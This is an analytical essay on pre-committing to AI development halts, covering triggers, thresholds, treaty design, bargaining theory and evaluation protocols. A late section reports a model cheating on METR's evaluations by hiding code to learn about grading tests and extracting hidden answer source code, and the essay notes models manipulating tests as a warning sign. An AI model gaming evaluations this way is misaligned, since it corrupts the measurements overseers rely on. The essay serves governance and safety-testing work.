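# Deciding AI halts in advance: fixed tests, thresholds and automatic consequences as protection against politics

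## What a halt decision consists of and where politics can enter

A conditional halt is an agreed stop to some AI training or deployment that takes effect only if a stated condition comes true. A plain moratorium has no such condition. An example is the six-month pause on training runs that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for in a 2023 open letter. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

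Proposals for conditional halts concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Their proponents fear that a developer may train such a model and then discover that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or escape human control. The condition that brings the halt into force is called the trigger. In most proposals the trigger depends on a test, in which testers measure what a model can do and compare the result with a threshold, the value or description it must reach for the halt to take effect.

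Developers who halt might lose millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, along with their place in the market, as Alaga and Schuett warned in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). A halt also affects governments, because countries whose companies lead the field lose part of their lead and countries that are behind gain time. Developers and governments therefore both have reason to pressure whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred. A decision is politicized when it is shaped by who gains or loses from it instead of by the evidence. One remedy is pre-commitment, which means binding a later choice now so that departing from it is impossible or carries a penalty. For AI halts, that would mean writing down the test, the threshold and the consequence before anyone knows whose model will be the first to cross the threshold.

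### An imagined case in five steps

Suppose a group of states has signed a treaty with a condition borrowed from Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Training must stop if a model can coach a malicious novice well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky pictured a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. He suggested more than 10 percent as one reading of "substantial". A company in one member state, the home state, has just trained a new model. The best company in a rival member state is about a year behind.

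Somebody has to choose which version of a model to test. A developer holds many versions of what the public thinks of as one model: snapshots from the middle of training, the finished model before its safety training, and the version on sale, which refuses dangerous requests. The home state might submit the version on sale, which would refuse the weapons questions and score close to zero, while the company's own researchers use a version that answers them every day. Governments could also dispute which models the treaty covers. Alaga and Schuett define frontier models as those close to, or above, the average capability of the most capable existing models, and governments could argue for months about what counts as close. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most treaty proposals use the amount of computation spent on training as a first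 filter, partly because outsiders can measure it.

The next part is the test. Its written evaluation protocol specifies which model is tested, on which tasks, with how many attempts and what tools, who runs the test and how they score it. If the protocol leaves open how long the testers may work and with what tools, the home state can allow them only a week and a plain chat window. These limits weaken elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and so lower the score. Karnofsky warns in his Carnegie Endowment primer that a model that appears to lack a capability may show it under different prompts, after further training or with more tools.

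The kind of test matters as much as the effort put into it. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make and release the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group working without it, but nobody can run that experiment. Laboratory trials with a harmless substitute come closer to it than written questions do, but they are expensive and slow. Sets of biology and chemistry questions are quick and cheap, and most testing in 2024 took this form. A low score on the questions is decent evidence that the model is safe in this respect, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous, a point that Scholefield and colleagues take from Luca Righetti. The home state will therefore press for the laboratory trial, which delays any finding, and the rival state will press for the questions, which the model will probably answer well.

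Suppose 9 of 80 novices succeed in the laboratory trial, or 11 percent, and the threshold is 10 percent. Because the sample is small, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 20 percent. The home state can object that the trial does not establish a chance above 10 percent, the rival state can reply that the best estimate is above it, and both would be correct. Unless the treaty already specifies whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval counts, whoever compares the result with the threshold can choose the method that gives the answer they prefer. Thresholds stated in words leave even more room for interpretation. Karnofsky, for example, deliberately left open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

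A test result above the threshold does not halt anything by itself. Some body has to issue a determination, the formal finding that the trigger has or has not occurred, and its members may have discretion, which is freedom to choose after they know the facts of the case. If a council of member states decides by majority, for example, the home state can block a halt by finding enough members who want something else from it, such as a tariff cut or a supply of chips, and asking them to vote for further study.

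Suppose the council nevertheless finds that the model has crossed the threshold, and the treaty halts work on that model "and similar ones". The company stops, but two weeks later it starts training a successor with a somewhat different design, which its home state classes as not similar. When the company has repaired the fault and asks to resume, the rival state gains from delay, so its delegates raise one objection after another until their own company has caught up.

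Pressure can therefore push towards a halt as well as away from one. Alaga and Schuett saw the same possibility among companies, where developers that lag behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up if different auditors test different developers. Closing only some of the openings may also achieve little, because an exact threshold does not protect the decision if the home state still picks which version goes to the testers.

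### How much existing proposals settle in advance

Proposals settle the consequence in more detail than any other part of a halt decision. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests stops training and deploying it, working on similar models, and publishing related research. Other developers are notified and do the same. The first developer, an outside auditor or both together then investigate the failure, the first developer adds safeguards, and work resumes only once the model reaches a safety threshold. The process applies "whenever, and each time" a model fails.

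Karnofsky's framework defines the halt more loosely. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model shows capability X, measure Y will be in place or work will stop. In his weapons example, the measures are safeguards that a determined user reliably fails to get around, and security good enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the model. The halt therefore depends on two findings, that the capability is present and that the measures are inadequate, and a politician who loses the argument over one can still contest the other. AI companies have adopted safety policies of this kind, mostly on their own authority.

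The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend comes closest to an automatic consequence, one that follows from a finding without a further decision. Government AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would examine every model above a compute threshold. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused, without voting on whether to do so. Each state would still be responsible for enforcing the pause at home.

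The proposals largely leave open the condition that would trigger a halt. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme, and they decline to suggest one. They say it should be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that it lets dangerous models through. They also leave "similar" models undefined, listing design, size, training data and compute as possible yardsticks. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent already agreed that laboratories should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so the disagreement is over what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has the same gap in the phrase "unacceptable risk", and it would also have the institutes set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it.

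In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It said that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that a credible one "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic did not propose any of these three terms, but offered to convene discussions. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that there were no agreed thresholds, that no body had the standing to call a pause, and that the companies involved were direct competitors.

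Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired the risk group of the international body against money laundering, tried to make the condition for a halt easier to agree on. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argued in September that the two governments should negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast to go. They would agree on early warning signs, and specified development steps would slow or pause before a model reached the dangerous capability. Her candidates include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual increases in computing. The two sides would need to share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, but not each other's values. But "rapid", "sharp"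 and "unusual" are all matters of degree, and the halt begins only when the signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, which somebody has to judge. The list is more concrete than "unacceptable risk", but it still needs numbers to work as a trigger.

The proposals offer more options for who decides. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which progressively shift the power to test models and to enforce and lift halts away from developers.

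| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, an outside party or both | Nobody; only public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
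| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

They think the mutual auditor offers the most promising balance of desirability and feasibility, but expect developers to hesitate before giving one auditor so much power, especially if it has discretion and must make subjective judgments. This is an argument for fixed rules separate from fairness after the event, because parties may refuse to sign an agreement if they cannot foresee what it commits them to.

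Giving the decision to governments brings back the problem of the home state. Scholefield and colleagues note that a safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. The officials with the best access to a model would then work for the government with the most to lose from a halt. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty works against this by requiring that the institutes be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so an inconclusive test should count against the developer. Righetti assumes the opposite default, under which regulators must show that the model is dangerous, and doubt favours whoever wants to continue.

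Nobody has a firm rule for ending a halt. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for resuming might be higher than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. But they concede that the decision will probably require assessing each case as a whole, and that whoever makes it "will likely need discretion". Karnofsky's framework includes another way out, an escape clause that lets a party suspend its obligation under stated conditions. For example, a company might stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise came close to building more capable models. Under a voluntary policy, the company itself would judge how close the rival was.

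Companies that tried to settle all this among themselves would also run into US antitrust law, which treats agreements between competitors to limit output especially harshly. A coordinated pause is, in form, such an agreement. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defectors) would also prove an unlawful agreement. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, but he saw no sign of one coming.

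### Where diplomacy stands

As of late November 2026, there is no agreed international rule for halting AI development. The commitments governments have obtained or exchanged concern audits, communication and military use.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the administration's preferred name for advanced AI. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment, judges the accord by the legal standard for that committee's agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.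 It finds nothing in the accord that legally compels a signatory to change its behaviour. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly on standards and best practices.

A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. A president who weighs guardrails against his country's lead would presumably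 weigh a halt the same way.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo aggregates market news and is a weak source. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described a narrower understanding on television the next day, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. That restricts one use of AI but not its training. The planned exchange of testing practices is closer to a component of a halt rule, since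 two governments that learn each other's methods could in time write a common evaluation protocol. Trump and Xi expect to meet next in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

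## The case for deciding before the facts are known

No government has yet written a trigger for an AI halt, so it is still possible to fix one in advance. The argument for doing so is that people can bend a decision in their own favour only if it is still open once they know who will be hurt. A rule fixed earlier settles the decision before anyone knows. And because the states that write the rule cannot tell whose model it will stop, they can agree on a fair one. Economists and lawyers worked out most of the theory behind this argument in other fields, and it supports some parts much better than others.

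### Taking the choice out of reach

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up some of his freedom. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer just announces that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, and a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

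The same device protects people from threats and pleas. A bank manager cannot open a vault with a time lock before the set hour, so a robber gains nothing by threatening him. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a grade once the university had recorded it, which spared them from students' pleas. In both cases the person under pressure cannot grant what the other side wants, and the other side knows it beforehand. Under a halt agreement, council members must therefore lose the power to refuse a halt before any company has a model near the threshold, and every government must know they have lost it.

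Schelling described another protection, a narrow agenda. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one of them can threaten to raise some unrelated tariff unless it gets its way. The threat fails if the other side's delegates are authorized to discuss only cheese and cars. Likewise, officials whose only power is to compare a test result with a threshold could do much less for a home state that offered them tariff cuts or chips.

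But a government can start manipulating the rule before it is certain whom a halt would hurt. If its companies lead by a year, it can guess that a halt would hit them first and press for a lenient rule while the text is still in draft. A vault also keeps out robbers, who have no right to the money, whereas the governments bound by a treaty can rewrite it together. The agreement therefore holds only if it is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties would not jointly prefer to set it aside when the time comes.

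### Plans that lose their appeal when they fall due

Leaving decisions open can do harm even when nobody is biased. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) assumes a society that agrees on its goal and policymakers who understand the effects of their actions. The paper shows that when these policymakers choose the best action in the circumstances at each moment, society still ends up worse off than it would under a well-chosen fixed rule.

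One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. If people were sure the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, the best remaining option is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, but a government that made a habit of this would discourage inventors.

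The mathematics shows what the policymaker leaves out. In a version with two periods, S stands for how well society meets its goal, x₁ and x₂ for what people do in each period, and π₂ for the policy chosen in the second. X₁ and X₂ are the functions that relate people's actions to policy. A policymaker with discretion looks only at the effects still to come and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

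The best plan would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The policy people expect affects what they do in the first period, when they are guessing what the government will do later. This effect disappears only if their early actions do not depend on later policy or make no difference to the goal. As Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on conflict between groups.

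AI developers are in the position of people who build on a flood plain. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a training run that may cross the threshold will ask whether its government would stop it afterwards. Once the model exists and hospitals and ministries depend on it, even an honest government might conclude that extra safeguards are better than a halt. A company that foresees this will go ahead. If it expected a halt, it might approach the threshold more slowly or work on safeguards first. Much of the benefit of a firm rule would therefore come before any company crosses the threshold.

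Kydland and Prescott's theory allows for conditional promises, because policy can depend on what people observe later. But it assumes that somebody can list those observations in advance and knows the best response to each. It also explains why governments will want to abandon a promise, but it provides nothing to hold them to it. The remedy mentioned in the flood plain example is a law against building the houses, which is easier to keep than a promise to leave existing houses unprotected. A trigger that stops a training run before the company has spent the money would have the same advantage over one that withdraws a finished model.

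### How much to write down

The legal paper *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before people act, while courts settle what a standard, such as a ban on reckless driving, requires when they judge what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to make, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what they mean and courts have to work it out. Kaplow added that people are more likely to do what the law intends if they can easily find out how it applies to them.

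A rule is therefore worth the extra effort of writing it if people apply it often. Under a conditional halt they would, even if halts were rare, because somebody would compare every new frontier model with the threshold and every developer would want to predict the result before training. Kaplow also separated the timing of a law from its level of detail. A rule fixed in advance can be long and full of conditions, and a standard applied afterwards can be very simple. Critics who assume that an advance trigger has to be one crude number confuse the two. A detailed trigger might catch fewer harmless models and miss fewer dangerous ones, though it would take longer to negotiate.

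Kaplow's comparison assumes that a court will give a standard its meaning, but disputes between states often have no such court. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements on three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have given outsiders authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The paper observes that where international courts and agencies are weak, the states bound by a vague norm are usually the ones who interpret it. Each developer's home state would then decide for itself what a treaty against models of "unacceptable risk" covered.

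Strong delegation to a court can make up for vague wording. The founders of the European Economic Community banned price-fixing agreements by name and left the European Court to apply a general standard to abuses they could not foresee. States that will not accept a judge can write more detailed rules instead. Abbott and colleagues rate the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. *The Concept of International Delegation* adds that precision, though a mark of legalization, can be a sign of low delegation. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted clear and specific definitions of each offence to avoid giving the court broad authority.

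Arms control treaties are the obvious model for two rivals who trust no third party to judge between them, but those treaties dealt largely with things the other side could count, such as missiles. Satellite photographs cannot show what an AI model is capable of. Someone has to get access to the model and test it, so a halt agreement probably needs more delegation than those treaties had, however precise its text.

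### What signing is worth to a state that expects to lead

The claim that states can agree on a fair rule because they do not know whom it will hit depends on how uncertain they are. Suppose that when the trigger occurs, the state in the lead loses 6 by halting and the other state gains 10. The units are arbitrary. For a state whose chance of being the leader is p, signing is worth

−6p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 16p.

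If each state is equally likely to lead, signing is worth +2 to each, and both should sign. If one state has a 90 percent chance of leading, signing is worth −4.4 to it, and it should refuse. A state breaks even when 10 − 16p = 0, so its chance of leading is 10/16, or 62.5 percent.

| Chance that state A leads | Value of signing to A | Value of signing to B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | +2 | +2 |
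| 62.5 percent | 0 | +4 |
| 90 percent | −4.4 | +8.4 |
| 100 percent | −6 | +10 |

The two values add up to 4 in every row, so the joint gain does not depend on uncertainty. Uncertainty only affects whether both states expect a share of it. If the leader's loss is L and the other state's gain is G, a state breaks even when its chance of being the leader is G/(G + L). When a halt only transfers an advantage from one state to the other, G equals L, the break-even chance is 50 percent, and a state even slightly more likely than not to lead should refuse.

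The present race has a known leader. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that states' incentives at signing may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the runner-up, and assumes that American models are about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones. But each state has to consider its chance of leading when the trigger occurs, which could be years away. As a rough illustration, suppose the lead drifts at random with a standard deviation of 7 months over the first year. The United States would then have an 84 percent chance of still leading after one year, and its chance would fall to 62.5 percent only after about ten years. Real leads may change faster, for instance after a breakthrough or a cut in chip supplies. But if they behave roughly like this, the United States would refuse the bargain in the example unless it thought the trigger was a long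 way off.

States also act on their own estimates of their chances of leading, which may be too optimistic. If Washington and Beijing each put theirs at 70 percent, each would value signing at −1.2 and refuse, although signing would bring them a combined gain of 4.

A state may also doubt that the trigger will ever occur. If it puts the probability at q, it multiplies the value of signing by q, which changes its size but not its sign. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment presents if-then commitments as a possible compromise between people who think dangerous capabilities are imminent and people who think they are far off, since the sceptics expect the commitment to require little beyond running tests. In the example, a state with a 90 percent chance of leading that puts q at 2 percent expects to lose only about 0.09 by signing, and it might accept that for the sake of good relations.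 But it would be signing because it didn't expect the rule ever to apply, and it would probably resist hard once the trigger came near.

A transfer could persuade a state that is likely to lead to sign. Schelling noted that some agreements depend on a way to redistribute the gains, often through a concession on another matter. If the state has a 90 percent chance of leading, a transfer at signing worth between 4.4 and 8.4 would leave both states better off, and at 6.4 each would gain 2. The transfer could be market access or chips. This fits the narrow agenda, because the states would be trading tariffs for a signature, not for a finding about a particular model.

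The example so far leaves out the danger that a halt averts. If each state values averting it at s, signing is worth 10 + s − 16p, and a state with a 90 percent chance of leading gains from signing if s is above 4.4. On the day of the trigger, halting is worth s − 6 to the leader. If s is between 4.4 and 6, the likely leader would sign but later want to escape, so pre-commitment would determine whether it halted. If s is above 6, the leader would be willing to halt anyway, provided its rival did too. A state that is certain to lead signs only if s is above 6. Binding such a state adds nothing unless its view of the danger changes between signing and the trigger, for example because a new government listens more to its AI companies. When s is above 6, the belief that AI is dangerous matters more than ignorance about who will lead. Finke similarly argues that states strongly convinced of the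 danger of nuclear weapons accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have found too intrusive.

### Where the discretion goes

The main objection to deciding in advance is that it only moves discretion to whoever writes, reads or applies the rule. Schelling saw this in his own example of the house. The seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, so the bet has only shifted "the locus and personnel of the negotiation". According to *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), contracts between governments and central banks that are meant to prevent inflation also "merely relocate" the motive for breaking the plan, because a bank and a government together can no more bind themselves than the bank can alone. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, each state enforces the pause at home. A state that promises to stop its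 own leading company is in much the same position as a government that signs such a contract with its central bank.

The people who write the rule can choose a test on which their own country's models do badly, or set a compute threshold just above their own companies' next training run. Once the text is final, its readers can argue over the words. Schelling described how negotiators undo a commitment by showing that a term such as "productivity" has several meanings, so that nobody can tell whether the other side has kept its promise. The term "similar models" would be open to the same argument. Precise wording helps, but Abbott and colleagues note that it can also create exceptions and loopholes. When the rule is exact, people will press the testers who apply it instead. A state that dislikes the result can also leave, since most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it judges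 for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

Finke would deliberately leave open the conditions for lifting restrictions. He recommends a fixed-period limit on the computing power used for training, while a new organization works out the conditions under which developers can safely go further. He would not set those conditions now because a condition everybody can check tends to be a poor measure of the actual risk. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed gave specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Lifting restrictions also depends on safety research that nobody has done yet. His argument has less force against deciding in advance what triggers a halt, because testers can already measure many dangerous capabilities, if imperfectly.

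Defenders of fixed rules can reply that moving discretion to an earlier time is itself a gain. In the example, a state deciding on the day of the trigger knows it will lose 6, while the same state deciding years earlier, with a 60 percent chance of leading, expects to gain 0.4. Drafters also have to choose words that apply to everyone. On a council, the home state can ask for leniency towards one model, but a lenient test written into the treaty would also let the rival's models through, so a state that fears losing its lead has reason to be careful about proposing one. This restraint is weaker if the drafters can base the leniency on a feature that only their own models have.

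It also helps to make discretion public. Abbott and colleagues argue that once states accept a commitment as a legal rule, they can no longer legitimately argue about it purely in terms of interests or power, and have to argue from its text, purpose and history. A council member who votes for further study in return for chips need not give any such reason. Public commitments are also harder to abandon, but Schelling warned that this works only if outsiders can see both the promise and the outcome. Tests for dangerous capabilities only partly meet that condition. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, test designers often try to keep the tasks off the public web so that developers do not train models on them. Governments could publish the procedure and the threshold, but outsiders would still have to trust whoever holds the questions.

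Some discretion will remain, and it matters who has it. Schelling imagined institutions that would hold contracts like the house buyer's for many clients. They would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, so nobody could tempt them to make an exception. A testing body might come close to this if it judged every frontier model from every member state, because the other companies would stop trusting it if it did one of them a favour. A panel that met only when a model seemed to have crossed the threshold would have no such reputation to protect.

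## Fixing the test procedure

A testing body that treats every company alike can still get different results from the same model, because running a test involves many small choices. If a treaty leaves these choices to the testers, governments will lobby over each one that matters to them. An evaluation protocol removes this opportunity if two honest teams following it separately would reach the same answer.

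### What a protocol has to settle

Some AI researchers already write protocols for their own experiments, to keep themselves from changing the method until they like the result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems that do research, would have auditors register the model, tasks, tools, budgets, validity rules, stopping procedure and statistical analysis before the run begins. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, adds the rule for turning a score into a decision and the deviations testers may make. A halt protocol would need at least the following.

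| Item to fix | What could happen if the protocol leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer submits a version that refuses dangerous requests |
| Tasks | Testers drop tasks after seeing which ones the model solves |
| Tools and surrounding software | One team uses a plain chat window, another a full set of tools |
| Elicitation effort | One team stops after a week, another trains the model further for months |
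| Number of attempts | One team allows a single try, another allows ten |
| Scoring | Teams disagree about partial success |
| Cheating | Teams count it as failure or success, or leave it out |
| Missing runs | A software crash lowers the score for one team and not for the other |
| Voiding a test | The home state finds a fault once it has seen the score |

The model version is hard to fix because the treaty will apply to models that nobody has built yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) dealt with this problem by describing models instead of naming them. On 25 March 2026, the team registered its method and a rule for choosing which future models to test. The rule covered mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI that were released after that date and listed on the OpenRouter marketplace, excluding small and special-purpose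 versions. Six models later met the description. They did not exist when the team registered its method, so it could not have adjusted the method to suit them. But "mid-tier" depends on how companies label their products, and a company facing a halt could choose labels that avoid the test. A treaty would need features that are harder to relabel, such as the amount of computation used in training. It should also entitle testers to a version without safeguards. When METR (2026), a research organization that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided both the final version and a "railfree" one.

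Test tasks can be chosen before any model is run. For *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), researchers drew 50 tasks from a public set of 200 in advance and removed none after seeing the results. Treaty drafters could still favour a test that their own country's models fail. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose which models and how many prompts they tried before settling on a method, and treaty drafters could do the same.

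Elicitation effort, meaning how hard testers try to draw out a model's full capabilities, is the hardest item to put into words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published safety policies. Seven of the policies included an intention to draw out full capabilities, and nine covered when or how often to test. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such policies, bases its standard on what a malicious actor with the model's weights and code might attempt. Testers would train the model further, even on harmful tasks, connect it to the most useful tools and perhaps run several copies together. They could rule out a capability only if the model still failed.

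Two competent teams could meet that standard and stop testing at different points, so a halt protocol also needs to set amounts of effort, such as weeks of expert work and a computing budget, and list techniques to try. These should be minimums, because a model that does a dangerous task through an unlisted method is still capable of it.

The number of attempts matters most for tasks that a model solves only occasionally. A model that succeeds on one try in ten will usually fail a single-attempt test, but it has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries. The relevant figure depends on the danger. A criminal trying to break into a computer can often keep trying, while someone attempting an expensive laboratory procedure may get only a few chances.

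Government AI institutes have already practised agreeing on how to score tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise whose listed participants include Singapore, Japan, the European Commission and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. One part tested whether AI agents, which act through software tools, would commit fraud or leak private information. The institutes agreed that an agent failed if it carried out even part of a harmful task. It also failed if it refused the whole of a harmless task that contained a hidden malicious instruction. Singapore wrote guides for the people marking the runs, and two AI models judged the same runs to measure how often people and machines disagreed. A treaty could also adopt the recommendation in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that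 researchers register the exact version of any AI judge and what happens when it refuses to answer or judges disagree.

The institutes marked a run "NA" if they could not judge it, for example because of a technical failure. Their formulas count such runs in the total for the pass rate but not in the total for the disagreement rate. A choice like this can determine whether a halt is triggered. If a model solves 23 of 50 tasks, fails 22 and loses 5 to a crash, it scores 46 percent when crashes count as failures and 51 percent when testers leave them out. With a threshold of 50 percent, only the second method triggers the halt.

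Testers sometimes have good reason to discard a result after seeing it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents, dropped all its results for one agent because automated log analysis revealed data leakage, meaning the agent had access to information it should not have had. But a home state that dislikes a score will look for such a fault, and a long test usually has some fault. The protocol can list the grounds for voiding a test, set a deadline for raising them and give the decision to reviewers who have seen the logs but not the score. A voided test should lead to a new test, so that the home state cannot use the fault to clear the model.

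Faults in the protocol itself need a different rule. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its scoring criteria before producing any data and committed to leaving them unchanged even if they proved flawed. The original text remains the reference for every experiment run under it. First drafts tend to have gaps. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, needed a second version of its protocol to settle five choices the first had left open, including the minimum number of cases for calculating a miss rate. States could find such gaps before signing by having teams from rival countries try the draft on an old model, whose score no longer matters, and compare their results.

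### One model, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single open choice can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

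| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a treaty set the threshold at 50 hours, the model would pass under the first method and be halted under the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

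METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure because the model did not solve the task as instructed, but the model might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out these attempts avoids guessing whether it could, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is one reason the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success would overstate skill at ordinary programming, but in a test of whether a model can break into computers, stealing the answer from a protected part of the test environment demonstrates the skill being tested.

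A protocol could therefore set different rules for different dangers. It could also require testers to close the loophole and rerun the task, and to count the task as solved if the model still cheats after a fixed number of reruns. METR believes the instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so the protocol should specify their exact wording too.

METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is sensible for an advisory opinion, but in a halt decision it would give discretion to whoever weighed the evidence, some of which came from the company being tested. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked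 conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. The protocol should therefore also specify who publishes the result and when.

### One model, two scores on the same day

The ARC Prize foundation runs benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks for comparing AI models. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to work out. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

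The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and returns its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

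| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

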